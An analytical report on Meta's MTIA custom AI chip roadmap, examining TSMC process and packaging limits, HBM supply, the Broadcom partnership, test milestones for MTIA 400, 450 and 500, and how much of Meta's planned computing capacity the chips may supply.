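Meta's published specifications offer a weaker clue. Dividing 8-bit throughput by maximum power gives 5 petaflops per kilowatt for both MTIA 400 and MTIA 450, and 5.9 for MTIA 500, an improvement of about 18 per cent. TSMC advertises that its 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed than an improved version of its 3-nanometre process. The gain for a whole accelerator would be smaller, because memory and networking also use power. However, MTIA 450 doubles the memory bandwidth, and the power this takes could be hiding an efficiency gain in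 its compute dies.

MTIA 600 is the main alternative. The agreement runs through 2029, and Broadcom may have been describing a process that the partnership will use at some point by then. The claim could also have included Olympus, the chip planned for 2028 or 2029 that Meta has since cancelled, if Broadcom had a part in it. I put more weight on the delivery dates, but they aren't conclusive.

### Why the dies use different processes

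MTIA 300's network dies are made on an older process than its compute die, and the same may be true of the later chips. Circuits that do arithmetic get considerably smaller and more efficient on a newer process. SerDes and other circuits that drive signals off the chip shrink much less, because their signals must be strong enough to cross a circuit board or a cable.

The direct saving is small. Suppose that a wafer costs $16,000 at 5 nanometres and $20,000 at 3, and that a network die measures 100 square millimetres on the older process and 90 on the newer one. These are invented figures. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so, ignoring waste, each die costs

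$$\frac{100}{70{,}700} \times \$16{,}000 \approx \$23 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{90}{70{,}700} \times \$20{,}000 \approx \$25.$$

With two network dies in each accelerator, Meta would save about $6 per accelerator, or $3 million on half a million of them, but one tape-out costs several times that amount.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from reusing the network dies. If Meta moves only the compute dies to 2 nanometres, it avoids a new tape-out for the others. Making the network dies at 5 nanometres also leaves more of the scarcer capacity on newer processes for compute dies.

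Meta may well be reusing its network dies. All four chips in the March announcement have the same total network bandwidth, so one 5-nanometre die could serve the whole series. But MTIA 400 uses its connections differently from MTIA 300, so Meta may have revised the die without changing the total bandwidth.

MTIA 500's smaller compute dies would also be a sensible precaution on a first 2-nanometre chip, because new processes tend to have more defects.

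### How TSMC could slow the schedule

Making a wafer at an advanced node takes well over a thousand steps, many of them repeated for each layer of the circuit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips and that packaging and testing add about six more, for a total of roughly five to six months. Newer processes have more steps, so 2-nanometre wafers are unlikely to be faster.

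Production therefore takes almost as long as the interval between Meta's releases. By the time one chip arrives in large numbers, Meta and Broadcom have to order wafers for the next one. They may also have to order before they finish testing it. With samples arriving in September 2026, for example, Meta would need to start volume production of MTIA 450 by about the end of the year to deploy it by mid-2027. Ordering early saves months, but a serious flaw could make the wafers worthless.

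Packaging may be a tighter limit than wafers. In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging, TSMC places the chiplets and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board. The interposer has to be big enough to hold all of the chiplets and stacks.

A rough calculation for MTIA 500 shows why this matters. One gigawatt would power at most about 590,000 of the chips at 1,700 watts each, and fewer in practice because networking and other equipment also need power. Suppose that each compute die measures 4 square centimetres and a wafer yields 96 good ones, enough for 24 chips. The interposer also has to hold the memory and the other chiplets. If it measures 30 square centimetres, only about 16 fit on a wafer. The order would then take

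$$\frac{590{,}000}{24} \approx 25{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{590{,}000}{16} \approx 37{,}000$$

wafers for the compute dies and the interposers respectively. The sizes are guesses, but an interposer that carries eight memory stacks will always take up much more area than the compute dies alone.

Broadcom's other customers need the same things. The table gives the deployments Tan described in September, in gigawatts.

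| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 10 more |
| OpenAI | – | 1.3 | Over 5 |
| Meta | 3 in total through 2028 | | |

Tan put Google's orders at tens of billions of dollars a year. Rasgon added up the plans for all six customers and got about 30 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028, a figure Tan accepted as the demand if the data centres are ready in time. Meta accounts for about a tenth of that. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators in both years, with OpenAI second in 2028.

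Relying on Broadcom for TSMC capacity could help Meta, because Broadcom buys far more from TSMC than Meta would for MTIA alone and should have a stronger claim on scarce capacity. But Broadcom also has larger customers than Meta and could put them first in a shortage. TSMC also has to supply Nvidia, AMD and Apple. AMD already uses 2-nanometre dies in its MI455X, so Meta will have to share capacity on that process.

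Tan said that Broadcom had secured enough supply for about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, and that demand exceeded the 2027 figure. He told an analyst that a Broadcom plant in Singapore would start making substrates in the 2027 financial year and relieve a key part of the bottleneck. The analyst had apparently also asked about a replacement for CoWoS, but Tan spoke only of substrates. More substrates would help Broadcom finish packages but would not give it more interposers.

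Chips delivered on time may still be deployed late. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that unfinished data centres and a memory shortage could delay customers in deploying Broadcom's chips, and that this was one reason for Broadcom's cautious forecast.

### Memory

HBM comes from only three large manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. MTIA 450 will probably need HBM4, which AMD and Nvidia are also buying for their new GPUs. If each MTIA 500 has eight stacks of HBM, a gigawatt of the chips would need up to 4.7 million stacks.

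It isn't entirely clear who buys the memory for MTIA. Millward writes that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. But Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said on the same call that the growing amount of memory in its custom accelerators was reducing its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. This probably means that Broadcom buys the memory and resells it as part of the chip. Millward may have been thinking of ordinary server memory, which customers buy elsewhere.

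Wang (2026) reports in *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* that Meta is securing its own long-term supplies of memory, storage and optical equipment. Meta needs ordinary memory for all of its servers, including those with Nvidia GPUs, so these agreements may do little to help MTIA. They would help the schedule directly only if they include HBM that Broadcom can use.

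MTIA 500's memory capacity is flexible, so if the larger HBM stacks are scarce, Meta may be able to use smaller ones and still release the chip on time. The memory would still have to be fast enough, and no company can quickly substitute an older type of HBM, because the memory controllers are built into the chip.

A moderate shortage is more likely to reduce the number of chips than to delay the first ones. Since Meta has not said how many chips count as a mass deployment, it could meet its dates with fewer chips than it wanted.

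### Broadcom or another partner

Speed is the main reason for Meta to stay with Broadcom. Tan said in September that Broadcom had consistently taken Google's TPUs from definition to production without a second tape-out. If Broadcom could do the same for MTIA, it would avoid a delay of three to six months for each extra tape-out, on a schedule with almost no room for delays. Such a record would be unusual, since only 5 per cent of respondents in Siemens' survey reported success with first silicon. But Tan was describing his own company's work, and Google's chips have a much longer history than Meta's.

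Tan also compared Broadcom with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that works on TPUs too. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, he says that Broadcom was already shipping Google's TPU 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. This suggests that changing partners could delay Meta. But it is a single comparison of two different chips, and it comes from MediaTek's competitor. Google may have changed its plans for the 8t, or the 8t may have been harder to design.

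Meta already seems to work with other companies. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who describe MediaTek as a clear partner of Meta among Taiwanese chip designers. The sources expect Broadcom and Qualcomm to remain key partners and say Arm is also involved. They are referring to all of Meta's data-centre AI chips, which could include much besides MTIA. Since Tan expects Broadcom to deliver three generations by the end of 2027, a second partner for the main MTIA series would probably have to start with MTIA 600 or later.

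Meta has good reasons to add a second partner on a schedule like this. Two firms could alternate chips, giving each a year between releases. Meta would also be less exposed if Broadcom ran short of engineers or capacity, and could bargain for a lower price. Google has already added a second partner, and Tan told investors in June that he expected Google to have several sources.

Meta's reliance on reusing chiplets makes it harder to divide the work between Broadcom and MediaTek. If Meta's network dies contain Broadcom's circuits, a MediaTek compute die would need a compatible connection to them, and Broadcom has little reason to help a rival provide one. Meta could ask each partner for a complete set of dies, but it would then lose some of the savings that make frequent releases affordable. Its software would carry over more easily than the dies because Meta controls the architecture.

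Meta could also save a large sum by doing the physical design itself and buying wafers, packaging and memory directly. Thuener put the gross margin of Broadcom's semiconductor business at about 67 per cent. Custom accelerators have lower margins than the business's average, but even at 50 per cent, Broadcom would keep about $5.5 billion of every $11 billion Meta paid, before its own engineering costs.

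In exchange, Meta would have to license or develop the circuits that Broadcom now provides, negotiate with TSMC as a smaller customer, and pay for any faulty wafers. It would also need many more engineers in physical design and manufacturing, while it is reportedly losing chip engineers. The April agreement runs through 2029, so Meta appears to have chosen to pay Broadcom's margin for now, though Meta's long-term supply deals would be useful if it later took over more of the work.

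## July to December 2026: progress against the dates

By mid-September 2026, Meta had tested MTIA 400, received the first samples of MTIA 450 and nearly finished designing MTIA 500. Most of the evidence comes from one internal memo, one interview and Broadcom's calls with investors.

### Iris and its six weeks of testing

Reuters reported on 9 July that Meta planned to start manufacturing a chip code-named Iris in September (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026, *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*). According to an internal memo the reporters had seen, tests on the chip took only six weeks and found no major problems. Meta declined to comment.

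Iris is almost certainly MTIA 400. Reuters says that Meta unveiled Iris in March under its technical name, along with three other chips, but doesn't say which of the four it is. MTIA 300 was already in production by then, and MTIA 450 and 500 have the code names Arke and Astrid. The first MTIA 450s also reached Meta only in September, too late to have passed any tests by July.

On 2 September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the MTIA chip that Broadcom was about to ship as optimised for "inference and recommendation at scale", according to Statementdog's transcript. That fits MTIA 400, which Meta calls a general chip, better than MTIA 300, a training chip, or MTIA 450, which is mainly for generative AI.

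One account, 李's *Meta自研AI芯片“Iris”计划9月量产，2027年算力拟翻倍至14吉瓦* on Wallstreetcn, seems to disagree. It calls Iris the fourth generation of MTIA, while 杨, on the same site, gives that number to MTIA 500. But MTIA 400 is the fourth generation if one counts from MTIA 100. 李 may also have misread Reuters, which calls Iris part of a "four-generation project".

The memo fits less obviously with Meta's statement in March that it had finished testing MTIA 400 in the lab. Reuters doesn't say when the six weeks were. The simplest explanation is that they ended before 11 March and the memo described them afterwards. Advanced chips take roughly 20 to 26 weeks to make, package and test. If Meta ordered production wafers at the time of the March announcement, the first finished chips would have arrived between late July and early September, close to the date in the memo.

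Meta could instead have found a fault in the first samples, taped out a corrected version and tested it between March and July. Second tape-outs are common. But to ship any chips by the autumn, Meta would then have needed to order production wafers before it finished testing the corrected version.

The timing also depends on what "production" means in the memo. If TSMC only began the first production wafers in September, the finished chips would arrive between mid-January and early March 2027. MTIA 400 would then not reach data centres until 2027, at about the same time as its successor. If finished chips began to arrive in September, Meta could start installing them in the autumn.

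Broadcom's forecast supports the earlier date. Tan expected production shipments in the quarter that ended around 1 November, which would have required TSMC to start the wafers by mid-June. Tan has been right about a similar forecast. In June, according to MarketBeat's transcript, he said OpenAI's first custom chip was on track for production in late 2026, and in September he said Broadcom had already shipped it in the quarter to 2 August. This is only one case, though, and those shipments may have been small.

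The memo and Tan's statement are both forecasts, so neither can show that production of Iris began on time. Broadcom usually reports its August-to-October results in mid-December. A general statement that it is shipping MTIA chips would not show whether Iris was on time, because Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips before MTIA 400 was ready. In March, according to MarketBeat, Tan told analysts who doubted the programme that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was "shipping now", presumably referring to MTIA 300.

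Even if the chips arrived on time, installing them could be slow. MTIA 400 needs a new liquid-cooled system of 72 chips, and according to the memo, adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". Meta has gained some relevant practice from those GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs Nvidia systems that also link 72 chips, with liquid cooling, at its largest AI cluster in Ohio. But Nvidia designed the chips and links in those systems, and Meta has to get its own working.

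If production chips began to arrive in September, Meta had up to four months to install them before the end of the year, which is enough for a first group of racks. Mass deployment by 31 December seems doubtful, since MTIA 200 took almost nine months to go from first silicon to wide use, even though its system was simpler.

The six weeks of testing are still a good sign. 李 writes that checks on a data-centre chip usually take longer, and that a serious fault can force a company to redesign the chip or tape it out again. Such a fault would probably have made the tests longer. But the six weeks probably covered only the search for serious faults, not all the tuning a chip needs before it can serve users. Meta expected that tuning to take months for MTIA 450.

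### The first samples of MTIA 450

*Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's 15 September account of MTIA 450. TSMC delivered 12 samples on 1 September. In early tests, the chips performed within 2 to 3 per cent of Meta's simulations. Engineers immediately ran models from Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. Meta planned to deploy the chip in the first half of 2027.

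杨 reports that Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, said the tests had shown no obvious design flaws but that several months of debugging and optimisation remained. Production at TSMC was still ramping up.

Other outlets published the same dates. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid* (2026) is a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, and 信報財經新聞's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke* (2026) also quotes Song. These articles all appear to rely on what Meta told journalists in September, so they count as one source. A subheading in the 信報財經新聞 article says MTIA 500 will come out within the month, but the article's text says only that Meta would finish designing the chip in about a month.

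The close match with simulation is useful mainly for planning. Before a chip exists, engineers run programs on a software model of it to estimate how fast it will be. If the estimate is accurate to within 3 per cent, they can optimise kernels, choose number formats and work out how many chips to buy before the hardware arrives. They can also rely more on the same methods when designing the next chip. But a chip can match its simulation and still be slower than its competitors, and the result doesn't measure how reliable the chips are or how many working ones TSMC gets from each wafer.

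Twelve chips are also too few for some important tests. They would fill three of the 18 trays in a full system, so Meta could not yet test how 72 of them work together. They are unlikely to reveal rare faults either. If a fault affects one chip in a hundred, the probability that none of the 12 has it is

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89.$$

Engineers would therefore miss the fault about nine times out of ten. Some faults, such as MTIA 200's deadlock, are in the design and so are present in every chip, but they may appear only under unusual conditions. Engineers can create some of these conditions in a lab, but it is hard to think of them all.

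The models that ran straight away are better evidence. Meta claimed in March that its software would carry over between generations, but its published papers on kernels didn't include tests on a physical MTIA 400, 450 or 500. DeepSeek and Alibaba developed their models without MTIA in mind, so Meta's software can evidently run models other than Meta's own. Running them well will take longer, as it did on MTIA 200, where one important recommendation model needed eight months of work.

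Song also said that Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was shipping at the time. MTIA 450 will have newer competition by the time it is in use. Lee and colleagues, who include Song, wrote in October that Meta would soon install systems based on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. Because Nvidia's products are also improving, a delay of a few months would matter more for MTIA 450 than its length alone suggests.

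### Planned and reported dates

The table compares Meta's dates from March with what came out later.

| Chip | Date given in March 2026 | Latest milestone | Latest date for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Already in use | In use | – |
| MTIA 400 (very probably Iris) | None, but 2026 by elimination | Six weeks of tests completed; production planned from September 2026 | No new date |
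| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Mass deployment in early 2027 | First 12 samples received on 1 September 2026 | Start of deployment in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Mass deployment in 2027 | Design due to be finished around mid-October 2026 | End of 2027 |

MTIA 450 is the only chip whose date seems to have moved. The March date was "early 2027", for mass deployment. The September date is the first half of 2027, and in Yang's account it refers to the start of deployment. The two dates are compatible, but the wider window and the change from mass deployment to its start both point towards a later date.

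The date of the samples supports the same conclusion. If Meta tested them for six weeks and then ordered production wafers, the first finished chips would arrive between early March and mid-April 2027. If MTIA 450 takes as long as MTIA 200 did to go from first silicon to wide use, it would reach wide use around the end of May. Mass deployment before April would be possible only if Meta ordered the production wafers by about the time the samples arrived. Song's remark that production was ramping up suggests that it may have done so.

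The change in wording therefore does not prove a delay, but mass deployment now looks more likely in the second quarter of 2027 than in the first. If Meta originally meant February or March, that would be a delay of two or three months, which is short for a new chip but up to half of the planned six-month release interval.

The new date for MTIA 500 is more precise than the old one, and is the latest the old one allowed. If Meta finished the design in mid-October and sent it to TSMC immediately, samples would come back after three to six months in the factory, between mid-January and mid-April 2027. After another six weeks of testing and 20 to 26 weeks of production, the first finished chips would be ready between mid-July and late November. Meta would then have one to five months to get them into data centres by the end of the year.

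A second tape-out would use up most or all of that time. It would add at least three months in the factory, plus time to find the fault and test the corrected chip. MTIA 500 would then arrive in 2027 only if almost everything else went quickly. MTIA 500 is also probably the first MTIA chip on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which makes a second tape-out more likely.

These dates give rough release intervals for three different milestones. Only the arrival date of the MTIA 450 samples is exact, and the rest are forecasts or estimates.

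| Milestone | From MTIA 400 to 450 | From MTIA 450 to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| First silicon | At least 7 months | 4½ to 7½ months |
| First production chips | 5 to 7½ months | 3 to 9 months |
| Start of deployment | No date for MTIA 400 | 6 to 11 months |

The first figure assumes that the six weeks of tests on MTIA 400 ended before the March announcement, which would mean the chip's samples arrived by late January.

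The estimates for silicon and production are consistent with a new chip roughly every six months, but they are too broad to show that Meta is keeping that pace. The interval at deployment is longer. MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 will be six months apart only if MTIA 450 arrives near the end of the first half of 2027. If Meta deploys MTIA 450 in January or February, as the March date would have allowed, MTIA 500 will probably follow ten or eleven months later.

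The dates also narrow the average for the whole series. MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026 at the latest, and if MTIA 500 arrives in December 2027, the three intervals add up to at least 21 months:

$$\frac{21}{3} = 7\ \text{months}.$$

In March, Meta's dates allowed for an average gap between chips of five to nine months, and the range is now about seven to nine. Seven months is arguably still "roughly every six months", but nine would be closer to the yearly releases of Nvidia and AMD.

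In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, chief financial officer Susan Li said custom silicon would provide "long-term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage" while discussing how Meta would keep its options open for 2028 and beyond. The priority for 2026 and 2027 was to get as much computing capacity as possible. A delay of a few months to one chip would do little harm to the long-term aim, but it would leave Meta with less capacity in 2027 or more dependent on GPUs.

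The third-quarter results increased the pressure to save money. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26 per cent from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion, while costs rose 68 per cent, to $51.6 billion. Its operating margin fell from 40 to 20 per cent. In the announcement, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed the launch of Muse Wonder as a milestone and called it Meta's first frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available. Such a model needs a lot of inference once people start using it, and MTIA 450 and 500 are meant to make inference cheaper.

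### What MTIA 500 could learn from earlier chips

Meta's argument for small, frequent steps depends on its engineers applying what they learn from one chip to the next. They can do this only until the next chip's design is final, which for MTIA 500 was around mid-October 2026 if Meta kept to its forecast. The table shows how much experience Meta would have had with each earlier chip by then.

| Chip | Experience by mid-October 2026 |
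|---|---|
| MTIA 200 | About two and a half years of live use |
| MTIA 300 | At least seven months of live use |
| MTIA 400 | Finished lab tests; production chips probably just arriving |
| MTIA 450 | Six weeks of work on 12 samples |

Large-scale use of MTIA 400 and 450 therefore came too late to shape MTIA 500. Meta published MTIA 500's memory bandwidth, power and chiplet arrangement in March, so it had settled the architecture, the most important part of the design, at least seven months before it expected to finish in October. In between, engineers mostly turned that architecture into circuits, checked them and laid them out.

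Engineers could still use lab results. Tests on MTIA 400 had finished by March, in time to influence most of the detailed work on MTIA 500 and the last stages of MTIA 450. Samples of MTIA 450 came back about six weeks before MTIA 500's design was due to close. That was too late to change the architecture, but if engineers found a fault in a circuit that both chips share, they could correct it in MTIA 500 before paying for the masks. Meta may have planned the order with this in mind.

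Accurate simulation also reduces the need to wait for finished chips. If Meta can predict a chip's speed to within 3 per cent, it can find and fix bottlenecks in the design before tape-out. It could therefore apply what it learned from simulating MTIA 450 to the design of MTIA 500 before MTIA 450 was built.

However, simulation and a few samples cannot replace experience with a large fleet. Meta had to examine 1,700 servers to learn how often MTIA 200's memory produced errors. If a similar problem appeared in MTIA 400 in early 2027, MTIA 450 and 500 would probably share it, since they build on the same design. By then TSMC would be making MTIA 450 and might already have delivered samples of MTIA 500. Meta could try to work around the problem in firmware, as it did with the deadlock in MTIA 200. If that failed, it might be able to change only the masks for the chip's wiring, which is cheaper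 and faster than making a full new set. Otherwise the correction would have to wait for MTIA 600.

MTIA 600 is also the first chip whose design could benefit much from live use of MTIA 400. If Meta keeps to six months between designs, it will finish designing MTIA 600 around April 2027, when MTIA 400 may have been in data centres for about half a year. Meta could thus apply what it learns from live use only three chips later, whereas it can apply lab results to the next chip or the one after.

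Meta most wants to avoid designing chips for the wrong kind of AI model, and experience with older chips is of limited help with that. 杨 reports that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most advanced models, now tells the chip engineers what its future models will need. This guidance is probably more useful than any measurement on MTIA 400, because it concerns models that don't exist yet. In September it could no longer change the hardware of MTIA 450 and could change only details of MTIA 500. It should mainly affect later chips, which Song says will focus on higher speed and throughput and may use optical fibre to improve performance.

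### SemiAnalysis's criticism

Song described the roadmap as very solid. The research firm SemiAnalysis had taken nearly the opposite view in July. In the article that reported departures among Meta's chip engineers, Ma and colleagues argued that the company's infrastructure teams waste money on unnecessarily complicated projects and then abandon them.

Ma and colleagues' main example is Meta's purchase of Rivos for more than $2.5 billion. Meta was already licensing Rivos's technology for a future chip. It wanted only the team that worked on accelerators and GPUs, but the founders insisted on selling the whole company. About 30 per cent of the Rivos engineers who joined Meta have since been laid off, and others have left for another start-up. Some former Meta employees said Song had pushed for the purchase against the wishes of some of his staff and later lost interest.

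Rivos appealed to Meta because its processor design differs from MTIA's. MTIA applies one instruction to many values at once, an approach called SIMD. Rivos's design is closer to a GPU, which runs many small threads that can take different paths through a program (SIMT). This is usually easier to program, and most AI software is already written for it. Olympus was to be the first Meta chip to use the technology, but Meta cancelled it. Its replacement, Phoebe, is scheduled for tape-out in 2028, and some people inside Meta think the company could eventually cancel it too.

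Rivos also gave Meta the means to manage manufacturing and testing without a partner such as Broadcom. Ma and colleagues think Meta overpaid for this, because it could have built such a team for perhaps $100 million a year. At that rate, $2.5 billion would have paid for 25 years. This comparison leaves out how long it would take to hire a team and how much Meta could save. Broadcom's margin on a single gigawatt of chips could be several billion dollars. But Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom through 2029, so it has apparently not yet used this ability for its main series.

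The criticism most relevant to the schedule is about suppliers. According to Ma and colleagues, when Meta cancels a design, the suppliers chosen for it lose confidence and give Meta's next designs lower priority. Some prefer to work on chips for Amazon or Google. Because memory and substrates are scarce, this lower priority could delay a chip even after its design is finished. MTIA may be partly protected, because Broadcom probably buys most of the parts and has other large customers whose orders suppliers want.

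Ma and colleagues also criticise the GPU servers that Meta designs. For Nvidia's GB200 generation, Meta chose a version called Ariel, which has one CPU for every GPU instead of one for every two. The extra CPUs and their memory help with recommendation models but do little for language models. SemiAnalysis calculated that Ariel cost 14 per cent more to own and run than the standard version, and that the choice cost Meta billions of dollars. Ma and colleagues argue that such choices went against Zuckerberg's instruction that new systems must work for the whole business.

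In a general account of the Ohio cluster in October, Lee and colleagues said Meta chose Ariel because it allowed the company to give each GPU 800 gigabits a second of network capacity earlier than the rest of the industry. They also reported that Meta's large training runs for Muse Wonder spent more than 85 per cent of their time on useful work in the first stage, and more than 90 per cent in a later stage. These figures suggest that the cluster works well, but they don't address the complaint about cost.

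MTIA 400 is the most likely to involve a similar compromise, because it has to run both recommendation models and generative AI. MTIA 450 and 500 are more specialised. Song's objection to the cost of Olympus also suggests that Meta has become less willing to pay for one chip that does everything. Cancelling Olympus may have been a sensible response to the problem Ma and colleagues describe, even if Meta should have seen the cost earlier.

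The cancellation of Olympus probably helps the schedule through 2027, because its engineers can work on the MTIA chips instead. Ma and colleagues present it as a sign of disorder that managers in Meta's existing chip teams took over Rivos engineers for their own projects, but this may also have given MTIA more staff. Phoebe could later need the same engineers. With tape-out in 2028, Phoebe is unlikely to reach data centres before the end of that year.

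The progress on MTIA 400 and 450 is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of SemiAnalysis's article, because an organisation that could not decide who was responsible for what would have trouble delivering one chip that passed its tests in six weeks and another that ran models as soon as it arrived. But these results mostly reflect earlier work, since Meta finished MTIA 400 before the departures of 2026 and sent MTIA 450 to the factory between about March and June, soon after the departures began. Meta did much more of the detailed design of MTIA 500 during the period that Ma and colleagues criticise, so its first samples, due between January and April 2027, will be a better test of whether the departures have done any damage.

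## How much of Meta's computing the chips will supply

Meta could release every chip on time and still run only a small part of its AI on them. If it installs 100 of the 72-chip MTIA 400 systems by the end of 2026, those systems will contain 7,200 chips. At an assumed 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, they would draw about 13 megawatts. Meta's target for 2027 is 14 gigawatts, about a thousand times as much.

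Gigawatts are a better guide to volume than chip counts. The "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips that Meta had deployed by March 2026 were probably mostly MTIA 200s, which draw at most 85 watts each. At that rate, 300,000 of them would draw only about 26 megawatts.

### The targets of 7 and 14 gigawatts

Paul and colleagues report that Meta planned to deploy 7 gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and to double that number in 2027. Both targets come from the July 2026 internal memo that also gave the production date for Iris. This sounds like new capacity, but they also describe a plan to raise "overall computing power to 14 gigawatts", which sounds like a total. Other accounts of the memo don't make clear which is meant.

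| Meaning of the 14 gigawatts | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity in 2027 | Unknown | About 7 GW |
| New capacity in 2026 and 2027 together | 7 GW | 7 GW |
| New capacity in 2027 alone | 7 GW | 14 GW |

The News International treats 14 gigawatts as the total capacity Meta wants to reach by 2027. *The real reason Meta shares are surging*, a short market analysis, treats it as the amount added over both years. By either account, Meta adds about 7 gigawatts in 2027.

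Meta is very unlikely to be planning to add 14 gigawatts in 2027 alone. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) describes a Bank of America model in which 5 to 6 gigawatts of new capacity cost about $200 billion, or $33 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, 14 gigawatts would cost about $470 billion to $560 billion, more than three times Meta's highest spending forecast for 2026. Meta could lease capacity instead of building it, but it would have to lease most of the 14 gigawatts.

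The same argument gives some reason to doubt that Meta will add 7 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Stock Surges on Hidden AI Cost Breakthrough*, Bank of America concluded from the memo that Meta would add about 6.5 gigawatts that year, including 5.5 in the second half. Capital spending of $145 billion would come to about $22 billion per gigawatt, half of the bank's earlier estimate. The bank saw this as a sign that Meta could build cheaply, but the memo may also have included leased capacity or capacity that Meta already had.

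The 14 gigawatts are therefore most likely a level Meta wants to reach in 2027. If the count starts in 2026, the true total will be somewhat higher. The 14 gigawatts may include ordinary servers as well as AI accelerators.

### Broadcom's first gigawatt

In the April agreement with Broadcom, Meta made a commitment that "exceeds 1GW". Against the 2027 target, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{14} \approx 7\ \text{per cent}.$$

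That isn't a forecast of MTIA's share in 2027, partly because the commitment is a minimum for the first phase of a larger rollout. Meta's older MTIA chips would raise the share, as would the additional chips Broadcom expected to ship under a separate order in autumn 2026. But Broadcom starts delivering the first gigawatt only in the second half of 2027, so some of it may not be running until 2028.

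If half of that gigawatt is running by the end of 2027 and other MTIA chips add a quarter of a gigawatt, the share would be about 5 per cent. If all of it is running and other chips add half a gigawatt, it would be about 11 per cent. These amounts are guesses, but a share far above this range would be hard to reconcile with Broadcom's dates.

The share could be larger in 2028. Broadcom expects to supply 3 gigawatts in total by the end of that year, which is 21 per cent of 14 gigawatts. But Meta will presumably keep adding other capacity in 2028, so the actual share would be lower than that.

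### How many chips a gigawatt can power

MTIA 400 has a maximum power of 1,200 watts, so a gigawatt could run about 833,000 of the chips if nothing else used electricity. In practice, host computers, network switches and cooling need power too. Neither Meta nor Broadcom has published a figure for this. With an assumed allowance of 50 per cent on top of the chip's own power, the number is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{1{,}200\ \text{W} \times 1.5} \approx 556{,}000.$$

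An allowance of 30 per cent would give about 641,000 chips, and one of 80 per cent about 463,000, so the estimate can't be much more precise than "roughly half a million".

The table repeats the calculation for the later chips. An exabyte is a million terabytes.

| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip with the 50% allowance, watts | 1,800 | 2,100 | 2,550 |
| Chips per gigawatt | 556,000 | 476,000 | 392,000 |
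| Combined memory bandwidth, exabytes a second | 5.1 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

A gigawatt can power 30 per cent fewer MTIA 500s than MTIA 400s, but the 500s have more than twice the memory bandwidth in total. MTIA's share of Meta's electricity use can therefore differ a lot from its share of the computing work.

### What Meta is buying from Nvidia, AMD and Google

Meta made three large agreements with other chip suppliers in February 2026, shortly before it announced the MTIA schedule.

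| Supplier | Date | Size | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 17 February | "Millions" of processors over several years | Expansion planned |
| AMD | 24 February | Up to 6 GW, worth up to $60 billion | First racks in testing |
| Google | Reported 26 February | Billions of dollars over several years | Serving AI models in production |

The Nvidia agreement covers the current Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin ones, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026). It also covers CPUs, and Nvidia gave no price, so we can't reliably convert the "millions" into gigawatts. For scale, a million GPUs drawing 1.8 kilowatts each would need 1.8 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) reports that Meta already accounted for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. On 26 October, Nvidia announced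 that Meta intended to expand its use of Vera Rubin systems, which combine the newer GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs.

AMD's agreement is easier to compare with Broadcom's because both companies state the size in gigawatts. AMD's maximum is six times Broadcom's first commitment. AMD (2026) said that the first gigawatt would use a custom GPU based on its MI450 design, with shipments starting in the second half of 2026. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the chip has a third of the standard version's memory and is meant for recommendation systems.

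By late October, Meta had installed and was testing AMD's first Helios racks, each with 72 GPUs (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). AMD expected a broader deployment soon, but Meta had not yet deployed the custom GPU, so AMD's schedule for its first gigawatt is not obviously ahead of the schedule for MTIA 400.

Meta also has a financial reason to buy from AMD. Tech Monitor reports that AMD gave Meta the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. Meta earns them in stages as shipments grow from 1 to 6 gigawatts, if AMD's share price also reaches certain levels.

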